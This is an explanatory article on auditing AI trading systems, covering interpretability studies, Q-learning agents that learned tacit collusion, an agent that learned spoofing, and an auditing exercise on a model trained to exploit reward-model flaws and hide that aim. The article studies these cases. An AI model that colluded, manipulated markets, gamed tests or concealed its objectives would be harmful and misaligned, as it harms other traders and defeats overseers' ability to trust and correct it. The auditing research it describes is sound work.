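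To test whether a feature affects the output, the analyst changes its strength and runs the remaining layers. Setting the strength to zero is called ablation, and raising or lowering it is called steering. Replacing the true activations with the decoder's reconstruction would also erase whatever the autoencoder had missed, so the measured effect would mix the two changes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes adding only the change in the reconstruction to the true activations instead. Raising the first feature by 1 in the example gives (1.42, 2.06).

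### A perfect score that came from the labels

Roy and colleagues needed a correct regime label for every day, so they used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that sorts days into a fixed number of unobserved states. Its inputs were the S&P 500's daily return, its 20-day volatility, the gap between long and short Treasury yields, and the market's return above the risk-free rate. The model labelled 50% of days bull, 37.8% sideways and 12.2% bear.

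They then tried to predict these labels from the autoencoder's features. They scored the predictions with macro-F1, which rates each of the three regimes on false alarms and missed days and then averages the three scores. The maximum is 1, and the predictions in the first version of the study scored 1.00.

The researchers had in effect supplied the regimes through the network's inputs and training objective, then mistaken them for behaviour it had learned on its own. Its 33 inputs included the yield gap, the market's excess return and the VIX, an index of expected volatility. These were the variables used to define the regime labels, or close substitutes for them. The network was also trained to name the regime, a second task that carried a tenth of the weight in the training objective.

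For the second version, they removed the three inputs and switched off the extra task. They chose companies from historical index membership and added new regime labels built from data that the network never received. They also fitted an autoencoder to an untrained, randomly initialized Mamba.

| What the classifier read | Score on the original labels | Score on independent labels |
|---|---|---|
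| Autoencoder features, first version | 1.00 | – |
| Autoencoder features, with controls | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| Autoencoder features from an untrained Mamba | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| The 30 remaining inputs, without any network | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| Random baseline | 0.077 | 0.315 |

A plain logistic regression on the inputs predicted the original labels better than the features did, and training the Mamba had added almost nothing. With only one of the two faults, the score was between about 0.37 and 0.40, so the perfect result required both. Presumably the extra task taught the network to assemble the label from components in the three inputs.

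The first version had passed the usual checks. Its score fell when the researchers scrambled the labels, and stayed near 1.00 on data from later years and from the crashes of 2008 and 2020. These checks could not expose the fault because the data used to construct the label were among the inputs in every period.

Look-ahead leakage is a different fault, in which a model or a test uses information that nobody had at the time of the trade. For example, a list of today's large companies leaks information because it leaves out those that failed. Historical membership lists prevent this. Roy and colleagues describe their data as using such lists, but they also name survivorship bias as a limitation, which contradicts that description. Their labels may leak too. If they fitted the hidden Markov model to the whole period, data from 2025 helped to decide which days of 2008 count as bear days. That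 would exaggerate how well regimes can be spotted as they happen, but the results don't support such an ability anyway, since only 2.2% of the regime-change detector's alarms were correct, compared with 2.1% expected by chance.

The first version had also assigned separate functions to the layers, such as detecting crises and filtering noise, based on the gate values. With the controls in place, the average gate value is between 0.717 and 0.732 in every layer and regime. In the first layer, it is 0.725 in bear markets and 0.718 in bull markets. If A is −1, the network keeps 48.4% of its old state in bear markets and 48.8% in bull markets.

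Roy and colleagues call this economically negligible and describe the statistical effect as small. The second description is debatable, because the regime accounts for between 6% and 17% of the variation in a layer's average gate, and a common rule of thumb treats 14% as large. The gate hardly moves, but a fair part of its movement is associated with the regime. The study reports no experiment that changes the gate and measures the forecast, so the effect's practical importance can only be judged from the size of the numbers.

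A few features survived. One has a correlation of 0.79 with the St. Louis Fed's index of financial stress, which was not among the inputs. Another has a correlation of 0.77 with that index and 0.72 with official US recessions. But the features showed little relation to the market indicators SKEW, which reflects fears of extreme losses, and VVIX, which reflects fears of swings in volatility itself. The researchers think the surviving features probably follow the volatility in the network's inputs, which tends to rise when the financial system is under stress. If so, "financial stress" would be a poor description of what such a feature computes, even though it fairly describes when the feature is active.

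### When removing a feature proves little

Roy and colleagues also ran ablations. Removing the active features in the last layer raised the network's mean squared error by 0.122, compared with only 0.000019 for the same number of random features. This looks like strong evidence that the network depends on the active features.

Roy and colleagues conclude only that the features are connected to the output, and the ablation supports little more than that. It raised the network's error more than sixtyfold from about 0.0018, as one would expect from badly damaging the last layer. The random comparison may also have been too easy. Only 67 features in that layer were ever active, so if the random ones came from the full dictionary, most were already inactive. In any case, the network could not forecast returns. Its R², the share of variation in returns that it explained, was −0.008, slightly worse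 than forecasting the average every time. Roy and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that some features mattered specifically in bear markets, because the effect vanished when they selected features without using the regime labels.

Precise edits can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a 2024 counterexample by Makelov and co-authors, in which an edit changed a model's answer as predicted, but through a route the model did not use before the edit, so the explanation based on it was wrong. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a network does not use a route, because removing it may change nothing if the network computes the same thing along a parallel route.

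The survey therefore grades evidence for claims about mechanism. A feature that is active when the decision occurs is weak evidence. A targeted edit with the predicted effect is moderate evidence, and stronger evidence also requires controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative routes. The surviving stress features in the Mamba study are weak evidence. The survey also cites work in which autoencoders trained on randomised language models got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models, much as the untrained Mamba did in the Mamba study.

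### Reading and steering a language model's forecasts

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues studied a language model with some apparent forecasting ability in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025, revised November 2026). The model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, is fairly small, and Google has published its parameters. The researchers used a ready-made autoencoder with 131,072 features, most of which concern cooking, sport and other everyday matters. They had another language model write short phrases on 46 financial topics, and kept the 7,278 features that responded strongly and selectively to one topic.

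They first gave Gemma articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and asked whether each would raise or lower various economic quantities. One article reported that the bank BNY Mellon had lost a client for its exchange-traded fund services and was cutting jobs. Passive investing was the most active topic when the question was about the S&P 500, with 12% of the extra activity, and human resources was the most active when it was about employment, with 15%.

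A feature can be active without influencing the forecast. To measure influence, Chen and colleagues multiplied each feature's strength by a gradient, the rate at which the odds of "increase" against "decrease" change as the feature gets stronger. By this measure, corporate finance features accounted for 61% of the total contributions to forecasts of business investment. The method attributes forecasts to internal features instead of inputs, and it is accurate only for small changes in a feature's strength.

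The researchers also asked Gemma to weigh the topics itself. Its answers partly agreed with the internal measurements, but the correlation was not statistically significant for four quantities, including the three-month Treasury bill rate.

In the experiment closest to an allocation, Gemma chose between a fund tracking the S&P 500 and US Treasuries. As Chen and colleagues raised a feature publicly labelled "avoidance and caution in various contexts", the probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly. Prompting the model to be 10% or 20% more risk-averse made the probability jump suddenly, and it altered other topics by up to half as much as it altered risk aversion. In another test, the model chose between two equally risky projects worth $12 million and $7 million. Strong prompts about risk aversion eventually made it pick the worse project, but steering the feature never did.

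Since the prompt stayed the same, the edit caused the shift towards Treasuries. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not establish that the caution feature determines the unsteered model's choice. One could test that by lowering the feature in cases where the unsteered model prefers Treasuries and seeing whether the preference reverses.

The same gap affects the paper's correction of a forecasting error. For the 2008 crisis, Gemma predicted that the Treasury bill rate would rise, while professional forecasters expected it to fall. When the researchers raised a feature linked to quantitative easing, the central-bank policy of buying bonds, Gemma predicted a decline that closely followed the professional forecasts. But the researchers chose that feature knowing what central banks had done in 2008, and the correction does not prove that a weak quantitative-easing feature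 caused the original error.

### Portfolios built from features

Chen and colleagues also simulated trading on about 2.1 million Reuters news alerts from 2015 to 2024. Gemma classified each alert as good or bad for the company's shares, and the portfolio bought shares on good news and shorted them on bad news. The unsteered model called 67.6% of alerts good. Turning down a positive-sentiment feature reduced this to as little as 58.4%, and the portfolio's Sharpe ratio rose from 4.24 to 4.51. Prompting the model to be less optimistic cut the share of alerts it called good to 0.2% or less and ruined the strategy.

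In a separate simulation the features served as inputs to a logistic regression that predicted whether a share would rise.

| Inputs to the regression | Sharpe ratio, equal weights | Sharpe ratio, weighted by company size | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's ordinary final-layer activations | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| 50 labelled features | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
| All 7,278 labelled features | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

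A logistic regression is simple enough that its forecasts can be broken down exactly by feature. Each feature adds its strength times its coefficient to the log-odds of a rise, so a firm running such a system could itemise the forecast behind every purchase, though the features' names would still be guesses. Chen and colleagues report only averages, in which eight of the ten most important features concern economy-wide or market-wide topics.

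Look-ahead leakage makes the level of these returns hard to trust. Google released Gemma 2 in 2024, so the model's training text may cover much of the test period, including what happened to the companies in the news. Chen and colleagues reply that this advantage cannot explain the difference between the steered and unsteered versions because both have it. Their argument depends on the stated assumption that steering does not change how much the model relies on memory, and it cannot be used to estimate what a fund could have earned.

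The 50-feature result has another data leak because the researchers chose one set of features for all years by averaging coefficients over every training window, so the early portfolios benefited from later data. The version with all 7,278 features avoids this problem, but its Sharpe ratio falls from 5.22 to 1.99 when the portfolio puts more money into larger companies. This suggests that much of the gain came from shares in small companies, which are expensive to trade.

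The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues is another reason for caution about the comparison with ordinary activations. In sparse probing, where a simple classifier reads a model's activations, a better-built ordinary baseline reduced the apparent advantage of autoencoder features. In a test of controlling a model's output language, a direction taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, against 42.3 for an autoencoder method. Chen and colleagues took their features from layer 20 but their benchmark from the final layer, so the improvement from 3.67 to 5.22 may be partly due to the choice of layer. A benchmark from layer 20 would help settle this.

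### What Barclays researchers tested and what they proposed

Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, set out a wider programme for banks. Both work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, though they wrote in their own names. They tested their methods on small public language models, not on any trading system.

In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a sentence about a company with good earnings and checked at each layer which next word the model would favour if it stopped there. Early layers favoured "fall" and later ones "rise". This method, called the "logit lens", shows where the prediction changes but not why. The researchers also tried patching, which copies activations from a run on one sentence into a run on another. Across a set of simple sentences about finance, a few components in two of GPT-2's twelve layers had the most influence on the answer.

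The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Google's Gemma-2B, then trained a decision tree to predict price movements from the features that news headlines activated. The useful features included financial terms, ticker symbols and place names. The tree is a new predictor built from Gemma's features, so it does not explain a decision that Gemma made. In a causal test, the researchers steered a credit-risk feature while Gemma rated the sentiment of financial statements, and correct ratings of "very positive" statements rose from 654 to 953. The paper reports no comparison with equally strong steering in a random direction, so the gain may not be specific to credit risk.

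Tatsat and Shater only propose trading applications, such as steering models towards particular investment strategies and adjusting features to stress-test portfolios. A diagram illustrates the method with a patch that turns a "buy" on Tesla into a "sell", but it doesn't report an experiment. They wrote that such techniques were "not yet widely known or implemented" in real financial systems.

Their work has since moved towards monitoring. Tatsat and Shater (2026) published a version of *Beyond the black box* in the trade publication Risk.net in September. A month later, *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) described a research setup that reads the internal states of language-model agents and flags risky actions before they happen. Such a flag could stop a trade without establishing why the agent chose it.

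### Who can look inside

None of this work has explained a position in a live portfolio. Roy and colleagues studied a forecaster with no skill, Chen and colleagues simulated past trades, and the Barclays pair tested sentences and headlines. To explain the 4% holding in the earlier example, an examiner would have to find the features behind the 3% forecast, edit those features to show that they produced the forecast, and work out the effect of the cap from the optimiser's code.

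These methods could also help separate what developers asked for from what training produced. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted one autoencoder to a mathematics model and to copies saved during its reinforcement learning. Because the features stayed fixed, they could see which ones training had strengthened. These were mostly layout features, such as those for breaks between steps and the markers around formulas. Adding them to the untrained model raised its score from 5% to 19% under strict marking, which required both a correct answer and the right format. The trained model scored 17.5%. The scores changed much less when the marking ignored format, so short training had mainly taught the model to format answers in a way the grader accepted. Longer training did improve the mathematics. A trading firm could run the same comparison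 on its own trading model if it had saved copies during training.

An outsider could not examine a trading model this way, because neither a list of trades nor a query interface supplies the model's parameters. A surrogate would not help, since examining it would reveal the surrogate's features rather than the trading model's. Even the fund may lack access to the parameters if it rents a language model from a developer. Chen and colleagues checked their prompting result on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but they ran the feature experiments on Gemma, whose parameters are public. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's researchers, who work on the company's own models, have shifted from trying to decompose whole models towards monitoring and finding the causes of particular incidents.

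Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least for small models, than persuading a firm that fears copying to admit an auditor. Roy and colleagues spent about $20 on rented computing. An auditor would also need the training code and data. Three inputs and an extra training task made the first Mamba study go wrong, and Roy and colleagues found this out by changing both and retraining the network.

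## Trading agents that learned collusion nobody programmed

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) gave simulated trading agents a one-line objective, to maximise their own trading profit. The agents could not communicate, and each tracked only market prices, asset values and its own orders and profits. They still learned to hold back their orders much as members of a cartel would, and earned more than they could have by competing. The paper includes the reward function, so the experiments are a good test of how much a fully disclosed objective explains about agents' behaviour.

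### A market with two informed traders

The simulated market builds on the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In each period, participants trade a new asset that expires at the period's end, such as an option on its last day. Two informed speculators, the learning agents, know what the asset will pay. A noise trader buys or sells random amounts. Information-insensitive investors, such as people who trade on chart patterns, buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above, whatever the news. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and the noise trader, cannot tell whose orders are whose, and sets the price.

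A speculator's reward for the period is

(v − p) · x,

where v is the asset's final value, p is its price and x is the number of units bought, with a minus sign for sales. Later rewards also count, each period's at 95% of the one before. A speculator gains by buying an undervalued asset, but every unit bought raises the price and shrinks the profit on all the other units, including the rival's.

In an invented example, an asset is worth $1.20 more than its average value. The price starts at that average, each unit bought raises the price by one cent, and the noise trader does not trade.

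| | First buys | Second buys | First's profit | Second's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 40 | 40 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| Cartel | 30 | 30 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| First speculator breaks the cartel | 45 | 30 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

When each speculator buys 40 units, neither can gain by changing only its own order. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. If each buys 30 units instead, both earn an eighth more, but either could then gain by buying more. A cartel normally lasts only if its members expect cheating to reduce their later profits.

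When there was little random trading, the agents' average profit was about 0.75 on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel), or roughly 10% more than competing traders would earn.

### How the agents learned

The agents used Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every order size. A situation consists of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 possible prices, 10 values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, present and future, that follows from placing that order in that situation. After a trade, the agent updates one cell:

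new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation).

At first the agents mostly place random orders. Over time they shift to whichever order has the highest estimate. The economists ran each experiment 1,000 times. They stopped a run once neither agent's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

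An auditor could read the whole table, which is far easier to follow than a neural network. The table would show which order the agent rates highest in each situation, but not how the agent arrived at those estimates.

### Punishment after a large price move

When there is little random trading and there are many information-insensitive investors, the agents learn a price-trigger strategy. They trade cautiously as long as the previous price moved only moderately with the asset's value. After a larger move, they trade aggressively for a period or two, which costs them both money, and then return to cautious trading.

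Neither agent can see the other's orders, but in a quiet market a large price move is good evidence that somebody traded more than usual. The agents learn how to respond to price moves through training, without reasoning about what caused them. Early in training, aggressive orders look profitable because the rival is trading at random. Once both agents trade aggressively, the estimates for those orders fall, and after a moderate price move they eventually fall below the estimates for cautious orders. Cautious orders then keep price moves moderate, so the agents keep choosing caution and its estimates rise further.

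Dou and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. They forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period, and it made extra money at its rival's expense. In the next period both agents traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The economists also added unexpected orders from the noise trader. An addition equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on average, while additions of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off reactions of similar size, as expected if the agents respond to a threshold. Finally, the economists removed the previous price from the agents' inputs. The agents could no longer learn to punish, and their extra profit fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the reaction to past prices produces the extra profit.

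### Caution learned from bad luck

In a market with heavy random trading, an agent can infer little from the previous price about what its rival did, so the trigger cannot work. The agents still traded cautiously. When the economists forced one of them to trade aggressively, it earned more and its rival did not react, but that agent returned to its cautious orders in the next period.

The restraint here comes from a learning error called over-pruning in the paper. If an agent places a large buy order just as the noise trader happens to buy heavily, the price jumps, the agent loses a lot, and its estimate for that order drops sharply. The agent then stops choosing the order, so it rarely corrects the estimate. If the noise trader happens to sell instead, the agent makes a large profit and its estimate becomes too high, but it keeps placing the order and later results bring the estimate back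 down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Aggressive orders are the most exposed to luck, so the agent abandons them too early.

Over-pruning also occurs when the market has few information-insensitive investors, no matter how much random trading there is. The market maker then concentrates on matching the price to the asset's value. The speculators must trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and the price mostly reflects noise.

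| Random trading | Information-insensitive investors | Source of the restraint | Rival's response to a forced deviation | Average profit per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (0.1) | Many (500) | Price trigger | Aggressive trading | 54 |
| Heavy (100) | Many (500) | Over-pruning | None | 54 |
| Light or heavy | Few (5) | Over-pruning | None | 0.54 |

The numbers in brackets are the model's settings, and the last profit figure is for a noise setting of 2. That profit is much lower because each unit traded in that market moves the price about a hundred times as far. As random trading increases from the first row's level to the second's, collusive profit falls, then rises again as over-pruning becomes its main cause.

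### One reward, two explanations

The agents in the first two rows have the same reward function, learning algorithm and average profit. The only difference is how much the noise trader trades. An auditor could not tell from the code and the profit record whether an agent was limiting its trading because its rival would punish it or because it had learned to avoid large orders.

In the quiet market, the disclosed objective of maximising long-run profit does not explain why the agents trade cautiously rather than compete, because both behaviours are equilibria of the same game and consistent with that objective. In the noisy market, cautious trading conflicts with the objective, since each agent could earn more by trading more aggressively and its rival would not react. A firm that said such an agent holds a small position because "it maximises profit" would be giving a wrong explanation,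 even though profit is the agent's objective.

The right remedy also depends on the cause. Limiting an agent's memory of past prices might prevent punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make over-pruning worse.

Whether either behaviour counts as "collusion" is disputed. Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, while the economists themselves rule out any agreement, communication or intent. Their definition instead requires profits above the competitive level and an incentive to deviate at others' expense. This definition is easier to test on software, but antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, which these agents lack. Some economists' definitions would also exclude over-pruning, because nobody punishes a trader who deviates.

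### A profit-seeking agent that learned to spoof

In an earlier experiment, a similar objective produced spoofing, a form of market manipulation that United States law prohibits. Spoofing means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone can trade against it. A spoofer who owns shares might place large buy orders slightly below the current price. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids. The spoofer then sells to them and cancels the orders.

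*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) placed a learning agent in a simulated share market with 1,010 other traders. Ten of them predicted short-term price moves from the orders waiting in the market, so false orders could mislead them. The agent used Q-learning, and its reward was the money it gained or lost on closing a position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. It could buy, sell, do nothing, place a buy order slightly below the market price, and cancel or refresh such orders.

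To measure spoofing, Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and trained a neural network to recognise its order sequences. The detector reads 20 consecutive actions and gives a score between 0 and 1.

| Trader | Average daily profit | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rule | $517 | 0.000 |
| Learning agent that cannot place or cancel waiting orders | $405 | 0.000 |
| Hand-written spoofing rule | $48,627 | 0.842 |
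| Unrestricted learning agent | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Learning agent with altered reward | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Learning agent with altered choice of actions | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The unrestricted agent learned to spoof without seeing an example, because spoofing was the most profitable strategy. Byrd then multiplied the reward for every profitable sale by one minus the detector score, so a $1,000 gain with a score of 0.8 counted as $200. The retrained agent's score fell by about nine tenths and its profit by two thirds. In the other version, Byrd left the reward unchanged and made the agent less likely to choose actions that would raise the score.

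Byrd concludes that both altered agents learned to profit without spoofing, but the profits leave some doubt. The agent with the altered reward earned about 50 times as much as the one that could not place or cancel waiting orders. Traders who relied on waiting orders still lost about $86,000 on average, compared with less than $1,800 against the restricted agent. The agent with the altered reward may have found honest uses for its extra actions, but it may also have found a milder deception that a detector trained on one spoofing program does not recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only suppress behaviour the detector catches.

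### When the learned aim differs from the rewarded one

Byrd's unrestricted agent did what its reward favoured, and the fault was that its written objective omitted a rule the developer cared about. The over-pruning agents had an ordinary objective but failed to learn the trades that served it best.

Behaviour can also depart from the objective through goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different aim from the one its developers rewarded. The reward could not separate the two aims because both led to the same actions in training. For example, an agent rewarded for growth might have learned to hold recent winners instead. Its trades would look like growth-seeking until a period when winners fall and the agent, still skilled at picking them, buys more.

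To separate the written objective from the learned behaviour, an auditor can begin with the reward and the constraints. This takes only code and documents, and it rules out some explanations immediately. For example, an agent that cannot cancel orders cannot spoof as Byrd's did. The list of inputs can matter as much as the reward, since the agents in the quiet market could no longer punish after the economists deleted one input.

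**Retraining.** A firm usually runs one trained agent, and its behavior depends partly on chance in training. An auditor who has the training code, the data or simulator, and enough computing power can retrain the agent with other random seeds. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained a small language model nine times to set prices against a rival that often undercut it, always with profit as the reward. They then let copies of each finished agent compete. In four of the nine runs, the copies kept prices high and responded to a 10% price cut strongly enough to make it unprofitable. In three, prices stayed high but the cut was profitable, and in the other two, the copies undercut each other into a price war. An auditor who examined only one of these agents could easily mistake a chance result of training for an effect of the reward.

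Retraining with a different reward shows which part of the objective a behaviour depends on. When Dou and colleagues gave future profits more weight, collusion increased in the quiet market, as expected if the agents hold back to avoid later punishment. The change made little difference in the noisy market, which fits over-pruning.

Testing an agent by forcing it to deviate requires a working copy of the agent, its rivals and a market for them to trade in. Tran and Yu copy a running market, force one agent to deviate in the copy, and compare its rival's behavior in the two versions. Both versions use the same random draws, so apart from small irregularities in running the models, any difference comes from the deviation.

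The comparison can separate agents that look identical in normal operation. Tran and Yu also trained the same language model against a rival that always copied its last price. Pairs of the resulting agents charged twice their cost and earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. A pair trained against the undercutting rival charged the same price and earned 1.49 times the competitive profit. When the researchers forced a 10% price cut, the agents trained against the copying rival did not respond, while those trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full. Reading what an agent writes is a poor substitute for this test. Several models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train wrote of price wars or retaliation, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 retaliated.

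Tran and Yu also tested Q-learning agents in a version of Kyle's market without information-insensitive investors. When one agent was forced to deviate, its rival did not react, and the deviating agent earned an extra 23% of one period's competitive profit. This independently supports the over-pruning explanation for markets with few information-insensitive investors. The bias also disappeared when the agents updated their estimates for orders they had not placed. With much less noise, rivals did respond, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable.

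Testing with a one-period deviation can miss an agent that punishes only large or repeated deviations. The method is also hard to apply to a live system, because an auditor who cannot copy the market has to approximate it, and the approximation may leave out whatever the agent reacts to.

If two possible aims would lead a trading system to make the same trades in ordinary conditions, the auditor has to find or create market conditions in which the trades would differ. One of Tran and Yu's pricing agents, trained against copies of itself, charged its cost plus 0.50, close to the competitive markup of 0.47. It might have learned to calculate a competitive price or just to add 0.50. Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which raised the competitive markup to 4.7, and the agent still added 0.50. A fixed number is hardly an aim, so this is at most a rudimentary case of goal misgeneralisation,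 but the same kind of test would apply to a more complex agent.

To test whether the fund may have trained its agent to hold winners rather than seek growth, the auditor could simulate a market in which winners fall. The agent would need evidence of the change, such as a price history in which past winners have been falling for months. Without that evidence, an agent that seeks growth might reasonably buy winners too, so the test would not distinguish the two aims. If the agent had never seen such a market in training, it might also buy winners because it lacks skill, not because it has a different aim.

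An outsider who has only the trades can run none of these tests, and has to infer the objective from the trades themselves.

### Searching for an objective planted on purpose

Auditors who look for a learned objective in a real system usually cannot check their answer. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran an exercise in which the answer was known. One group trained a language model to exploit known flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. They also trained the language model not to reveal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the language model.

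*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Because only one team lacked the samples, its failure could also have been due to less skill or bad luck.

Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and a version that pooled the findings of many agents succeeded in 42%. Tools for searching the training data and reading the model's internals were key to success. The researchers had developed the agents on the same task, so success rates may be lower on other models.

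Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a larger scale, using 56 language models with planted behaviours such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator that could only converse with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool that needed no access to the model's internals used a second model to write many varied prompts and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read the internals, including sparse autoencoders, did worse. On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22.2% and hardly any tool helped.

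None of the tools let the investigator read the training data, which had mattered so much to the human teams, so these results may conflict less with the case for deeper access than they seem to. The investigator also failed to use some of the evidence from tools that read a model's internals. In one case, the autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the investigator did not work out that the model was writing fake solutions to pass tests.

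### What carries over to trading agents

Many of the auditing methods that worked on language models depend on language. An auditor can ask a language model about its aims, have it continue a half-written text, or search its training documents for a description of the behaviour. A network that turns prices into portfolio weights cannot answer questions, and its training data are tables of numbers that contain no description of an objective. The agents in the collusion study learned from their own trades to hold back when a rival did, so a search would not find that behaviour written down.

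Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that emerge in training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a problem that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. The collusive traders learned their restraint without anyone planting it, so it is closer to the kind that may be harder to find.

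In other respects, a narrow trading agent is easier to audit. It has fewer inputs and possible actions, nobody has trained it to deny anything, and an auditor with a simulator can easily run it through millions of market situations. Small agents also need so little compute that they can be retrained many times, which is rarely practical for a large language model. The finding most likely to transfer to trading agents is that auditors need to see what the system learned from. That would include the simulator, the opponents it trained against, and the historical data.

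### From simulated markets to real ones

The agents in the collusion experiments are much simpler than commercial trading systems. Two of them trade one asset at a time in a market whose rules never change, and each agent's policy is a table. Their training would have taken between about eight months and almost 1,600 years at one trade a second around the clock. A critic could reasonably say that real markets would change, and real firms would run out of money or patience, long before such strategies developed.

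Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such agents in simulated markets before using them in live ones, so most of the learning takes computing time but causes no trading losses. They chose Q-learning because it is easy to interpret and many more advanced methods build on it. Collusion through price triggers became stronger when they gave the agents a longer price history or other extra information. They also found collusion across a wide range of learning settings, and when the market maker was a learning algorithm too. They present the study as a proof of concept and call for further work with deep learning and with simulated markets estimated from real data.

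This answers the point about training time better than the one about realism. The two agents learned together in the same market, whereas competing firms train their agents separately, against opponents they choose themselves. Whether Tran and Yu's pricing agents learned to punish depended on the rival they had trained against, so agents trained separately may not develop matching triggers. Over-pruning should depend less on the opponent, because it comes from how an agent learns from its own lucky and unlucky trades.

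Evidence on whether more advanced learning agents collude is mixed. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which market makers using deep reinforcement learning settled on a wider gap between buying and selling prices than competition would produce. Tran and Yu cite a 2024 study in which deep-learning agents that set product prices ended up closer to competitive pricing than simpler agents had.

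Real trading systems may also be more alike than separately trained agents normally are. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can absorb individual traders' mistakes if those mistakes are independent, but that agents with similar training data or the same underlying model may make the same ones. Two funds whose agents had both learned to avoid large orders could then earn collusive profits even if the agents had never traded against each other in training.

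## Alpha Arena: language models that publish reasons for their trades

A language model that trades can write down why it is buying, which a network trained only on prices cannot do. In October 2025 the American start-up Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which it gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies and published their reasoning during the contest. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the set-up. Four of the models came from American companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4) and two from Chinese companies (Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1).

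The six models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a rise or fall in a coin's price with borrowed money. Every two to three minutes, Nof1's software sent each model a system prompt containing the rules and a user prompt containing prices, technical indicators and the state of its account. The model could open a long or short position in any of six coins, hold, or close. It received no news, and its only record of past decisions was its open positions and their exit plans. All six models had the same prompts and goal of maximising profit, and no human intervened in the trading.

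Mid-contest figures did not predict the final results. Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money by 27 October, but when trading stopped on 3 November, Qwen was up only $2,232 and DeepSeek $489, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. Claude had lost $3,081, Grok $4,531, Gemini $5,671 and GPT-5 $6,267. Two and a half weeks of trading with borrowed money is too short to separate skill from luck, as Nof1 itself warned.

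### One trade from prompt to exit

Nof1 published the user prompts, the reasoning and the orders, and outsiders could check the trades on Hyperliquid, the exchange it used. Nof1 withheld the system prompt, which includes the instructions on position sizes. Its post follows one trade that Claude opened on 19 October, when bitcoin was at about $107,980.

| Published item | Claude's entry | What an outsider can check |
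|---|---|---|
| Order | Buy 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage | Whether the exchange recorded it |
| Justification | Strong momentum, room to rise, recovery on the four-hour chart | Whether the prompt contained these facts |
| Confidence | 0.72 out of 1 | Whether high scores go with better results over many trades |
| Exit prices | Take profit at $111,000, cut losses at $106,361 | Whether the position closed there |
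| Invalidation condition | Four-hour relative strength index falls below 40 | Whether Claude acted on it |

In its reasoning, Claude calculated that putting up 40% of its free cash, or $3,323, at 20 times leverage would buy about 0.62 bitcoin. The position was worth roughly $67,000, or 6.5 times the whole account. Claude gave no specific reason for choosing 40% or for using the highest leverage the rules allowed.

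The justification was also selective. Claude cited a positive reading of MACD, a trend indicator, in the three-minute data but did not mention the four-hour reading of −1,126, which was improving but still pointed to a downtrend. Claude also described the four-hour relative strength index as recovering from "oversold". Traders usually reserve that word for readings below 30, and the lowest of the ten readings in the prompt was 35.8.

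Claude then chose to hold in 443 consecutive evaluations, until the price reached the target on 20 October and the position closed automatically. An instruction that Claude had written almost 16 hours earlier triggered the sale.

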